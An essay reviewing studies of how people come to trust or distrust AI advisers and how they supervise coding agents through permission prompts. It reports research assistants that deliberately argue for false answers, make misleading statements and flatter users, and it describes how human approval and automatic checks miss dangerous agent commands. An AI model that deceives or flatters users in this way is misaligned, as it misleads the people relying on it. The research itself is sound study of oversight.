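In the fourth experiment, 263 adults recruited online got advice either from GPT-5, a newer OpenAI model, or from another participant, always with feedback. In the final conversation, 90 per cent switched to the AI's answer if it had always been right and 55 per cent if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the shares were 51 and 45 per cent, not a reliable difference. The human advisers' explanations may have cancelled the benefit of a good record. Even when arguing for the right answer, these advisers made false statements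 in 35 per cent of conversations, compared with about 5 per cent for GPT-5.

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers starts high and is lost rather than gained. When the AI disagreed with people in the very first conversation, 83 per cent of them switched to its answer, compared with 50 per cent for a human adviser. This high initial trust resembles the expectation of a perfect machine in earlier research on automation. But the conclusion is slightly oversimplified. The AI was right in most of those first disagreements, which made people easier to persuade. Jones and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, in which the share who switched rose from 74 per cent at the start to 90 per cent after four correct answers, so a good record probably does increase trust somewhat.

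### Meeting a failure without knowing it

The students who used the unhelpful assistant and got no feedback met four failures in a row, but they had no direct experience of failure because nobody told them the answers were wrong. The researchers had chosen two questions that the student had confidently got right and two that the student had confidently got wrong, so an assistant that was always wrong disagreed with the student on the first pair and agreed on the second. A student who took agreement as a sign of competence would have thought the assistant was right half the time, and would have thought the same of the helpful one.

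Many of the students resisted particular wrong answers. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when students got no feedback and the assistant disagreed with them, 81 per cent accepted its answer if it was true and 48 per cent if it was false. Yet those who had been offered only false answers were no warier of the assistant at the end. Perhaps they were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was bad. In the second experiment, students rated the unhelpful assistant as wrong more often than the helpful one but followed it just as readily. Detecting a failure, trusting an aid less and relying on it less were again separate reactions.

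Earlier studies discussed by Jones and colleagues (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000; Pescetelli and Yeung, 2021) found that people could partly tell good human advisers from bad ones without learning the correct answers. One way is to notice how often an adviser agrees with what one already knows. Suppose a nurse is right 90 per cent of the time when she feels sure. On yes-or-no questions, a perfect adviser would contradict 10 per cent of those answers and an always-wrong adviser 90 per cent, so she would soon spot the bad one. Jones and colleagues deliberately removed this cue by balancing the questions. Their questions were also unusually deceptive, since 45 per cent of the answers that people gave with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong.

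The finding therefore applies best to questions on which people's confidence is a poor guide. Experts working within their field may do better without feedback than these students did. But people often consult an assistant about things they don't know, which leaves them little to compare its answers with.

The experiments have other limits. Participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, had no competing work, and completed the conversations in a single session. The assistants were also set up to persuade people of an assigned answer, while ordinary AI errors come from systems meant to give correct answers. None of the four experiments compared steady with alternating reliability, so they can't show whether the 1993 result holds for AI advice. But they give a reason to doubt that variation alone would help, since the mixed assistant's errors didn't make participants more careful when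 nobody pointed them out.

The change of model between the third and fourth experiments also gives some evidence of how versions differ. On the questions that the researchers used with both models, GPT-4.5 conceded that the other answer was right in 4.6 per cent of the conversations in which it had to defend a falsehood, and people rarely followed it when it did. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations. It also flattered people much less (in 8 per cent of conversations instead of 40) but made misleading statements more often when arguing for a falsehood. Some of these differences may come from the different participants. Still, if a user had learned to test GPT-4.5 by arguing with it and trusting the answers it kept defending, that test would have become less reliable after the switch without the user knowing.

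### Ratings that don't move

Even when people learn about every failure, their ratings of an aid may not change. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the data from the experiment on grammar, pictures and trips. Its 240 participants each did ten trials of each task, for a total of 7,200 trials. On each trial they saw the AI's answer, decided whether to use it, learned whether it was right, and then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right in future. The rating did not change in 67.3 per cent of cases.

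The researchers compared the changes in people's ratings with those of an ideal learner, who updates as in the simple counting model of trust but starts with an expectation weighted as a certain number of past cases. A slope of 1 would mean that people's ratings changed as much as the learner's. The slope was 0.49 across all ratings, so people seemed to learn about half as much as they should, but it was 0.95 among only the ratings that changed.

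Biswas and colleagues rightly warn against inferring that people either ignore an outcome or learn from it almost perfectly, because coarse use of the rating slider could produce the same pattern. Suppose a woman's belief falls by two points after each of five failures, but she moves the slider only in steps of ten. Her first four ratings stay the same and the fifth drops by ten points, so she seems to ignore four failures and overreact to the last, although she learned steadily throughout. Her ratings would also move less often after successes, because a success should change a high belief by only a point or two. In the data, ratings were somewhat less likely to move after a success, even allowing for how surprising the outcome was. Coarse use of the slider could explain this, as could a stronger reaction to failures.

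Some people never moved the slider in 30 trials, although the outcomes they saw were as surprising as everyone else's. By the end of a task, their ratings were on average about 30 points from the AI's actual accuracy, compared with 21 points for people who did move it. At least some of those who never moved it seem to have failed to learn, though others may just have been tired of the question.

This gives some support to the suspicion that trust ratings in the Dalhousie experiments stayed flat partly because some people didn't move the slider. It also suggests that how well feedback appears to work depends on what researchers measure. Jones and colleagues found that feedback had a large effect on which answers people chose, but a slider might have shown a much smaller one.

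### When an AI catches an expert's mistake

People often encounter AI through a professional who uses it. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) tested how clients react when an AI corrects the professional advising them. Their 157 participants played students choosing courses with a human adviser. For some, the adviser at first missed that a course was invalid. The adviser then caught the mistake by consulting a rule book or asking an AI to check the plan, or an AI monitoring the conversation flagged it. For the rest, the adviser made no mistake. All participants ended up with a valid schedule.

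People trusted the adviser much less when a mistake occurred. Without AI, the adviser's average trust rating was 85 out of 100 when there was no mistake and 64 when there was one. When the adviser could use the AI, the averages were 83 and 67. People who had seen a mistake were also less willing to use the adviser again. They did not trust the AI measurably more for catching the mistake.

Kim and colleagues call this an asymmetry, and it fits the idea that failures affect trust more than successes do. But a single success should barely raise trust in an aid people already expect to work, and an experiment with 109 people rating the AI couldn't detect such a small change. The AI was also right every time, so the experiment didn't test how clients react when it fails.

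Willingness to return fell least, on average, when the AI monitored the conversation automatically (by 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.0 without AI). This difference was not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. If willingness to return really does fall whatever the AI does, professionals have a reason to dislike tools that reveal their corrected mistakes to clients, even though people learn how good a professional is by seeing those mistakes.

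### How people supervise coding agents

A coding agent is an AI that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. One such agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, originally asked for permission before most actions, which put its users in much the same position as people watching gauges. Nearly every requested action is harmless, but one might occasionally delete something important.

Anthropic's usage data are observational, and the company published them partly to argue for its own product. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automatic check would replace most permission requests, and reported that users had approved 97 per cent of those requests. The company takes this as a sign that many people click without reading, a problem that *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". But if only one request in 1,000 is dangerous,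 a careful user would still approve 99.9 per cent of them. Users also rejected 39 per cent of the plans that the agent proposed before starting work, perhaps because they read plans more closely, or only because they have more opinions about plans than about routine commands.

Users supervise an AI agent differently as they gain experience. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that new users in an Anthropic study let the agent act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions. A third-party summary of the study, on jc-aiwiki, gives the share as over 40 per cent among people with at least 750 sessions, and reports that the interruption rate also rose, from 5 to about 9 per cent. Experienced users may have switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in, as railway signallers do with software they know well.

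Anthropic's text, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), suggests that trust builds gradually. It adds that the default settings required approval for every action, so some of the change may come from people adjusting a setting they never liked. People who found the agent unreliable may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session. None of these figures separates users who had met a serious error from those who hadn't, so they can't show how users react to failures.

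A test with a planted failure comes closer to the older experiments. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company, which replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Only 13.6 per cent refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

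One would expect this decline if steady reliability makes people stop checking. But repetition can explain only a small part of the problem, since about 83 per cent approved the command even early on. People who click fast may also account for part of the decline, because they reach 50 requests sooner. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files are at risk.

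Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Of the 116 that it let through, the testers had refused six. If both had reviewed every command, they would together have stopped 89.6 per cent, barely more than the check alone. The testers refused a smaller share of the commands the check missed (5 per cent) than of all the commands, which suggests that people and the check tended to miss the same ones.

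These figures would be more persuasive alongside the check's false-alarm rate, since a check that blocked everything would score 100 per cent. Anthropic reports that about 10 per cent of sessions at one customer, Gusto, include a block, and treats this as evidence that the check is working, but the figure would be the same if many of the blocks were mistakes.

### Practice, feedback and notices

One proposal is to let people practise on planted errors that are revealed afterwards. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, learning about four consecutive errors reduced the share of people who followed the next one from 48 to 21 per cent. The practice would have to cover the kinds of question people will ask, and be revised when the assistant changes.

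Its main drawback is needless distrust. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, the assistant was right in about half of the final conversations. A bad record made people follow its advice less, but didn't make them better at telling true advice from false. If anything, on one of the two measures, true advice had less of an advantage over false advice after a bad record than after a good one. People had learned that the assistant was bad, which would be the wrong lesson about one that errs once in 50 answers. Practice should therefore include many correct answers too.

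Extra checking also takes time. If practice leads a developer to spend ten more seconds on each of 100 permission requests a day, that adds up to about 64 hours over 230 working days, which is worthwhile only if the checking prevents something serious.

Feedback on outcomes has the best experimental support, but when an assistant is good, most of the feedback will show that it was right. The 67 per cent in the table suggests that such feedback can make the next error more dangerous. Feedback in ordinary work is also selective. If a radiologist and an AI both judge a scan to be clear, the patient goes home without a biopsy, and the radiologist may not learn of a missed disease for years. The radiologist will learn of a false alarm much sooner, because a suspicious scan leads to further tests. A better scheme would have someone check a random sample of answers, including those that nobody doubted,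 and report the errors by kind of question. That requires expert time, and some questions have no agreed answer to check against.

Individual users can hardly detect when an update changes an AI aid's reliability, so notices about such changes could help. If an update doubled an assistant's error rate from 5 to 10 per cent, a user would need to check about 435 answers before it and 435 after it to have an 80 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant difference. A developer can run that many tests in an afternoon. But users who learn only that something has changed don't know where to look, and in the robot experiment, people who had been told to watch for changes often reported one when there was none. If vague notices were frequent, users would probably either grow suspicious of all the aid's answers or start dismissing the notices. A lawyer told that the new version makes more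 mistakes with dates in contracts, for example, would at least know what to check. But like other descriptions of when an aid fails, the notice might also lead her to check everything else less.

These findings don't justify making an assistant less reliable on purpose. The 1993 result concerned people who could see a failure if they looked, whereas an unmarked error in an AI answer may teach the reader nothing and still do harm. Anyone who wants users to encounter failures can plant them safely. The research company did this by changing only the text of a request, so nothing ran when a user approved the dangerous command. The developer could then immediately tell the user what she had missed.
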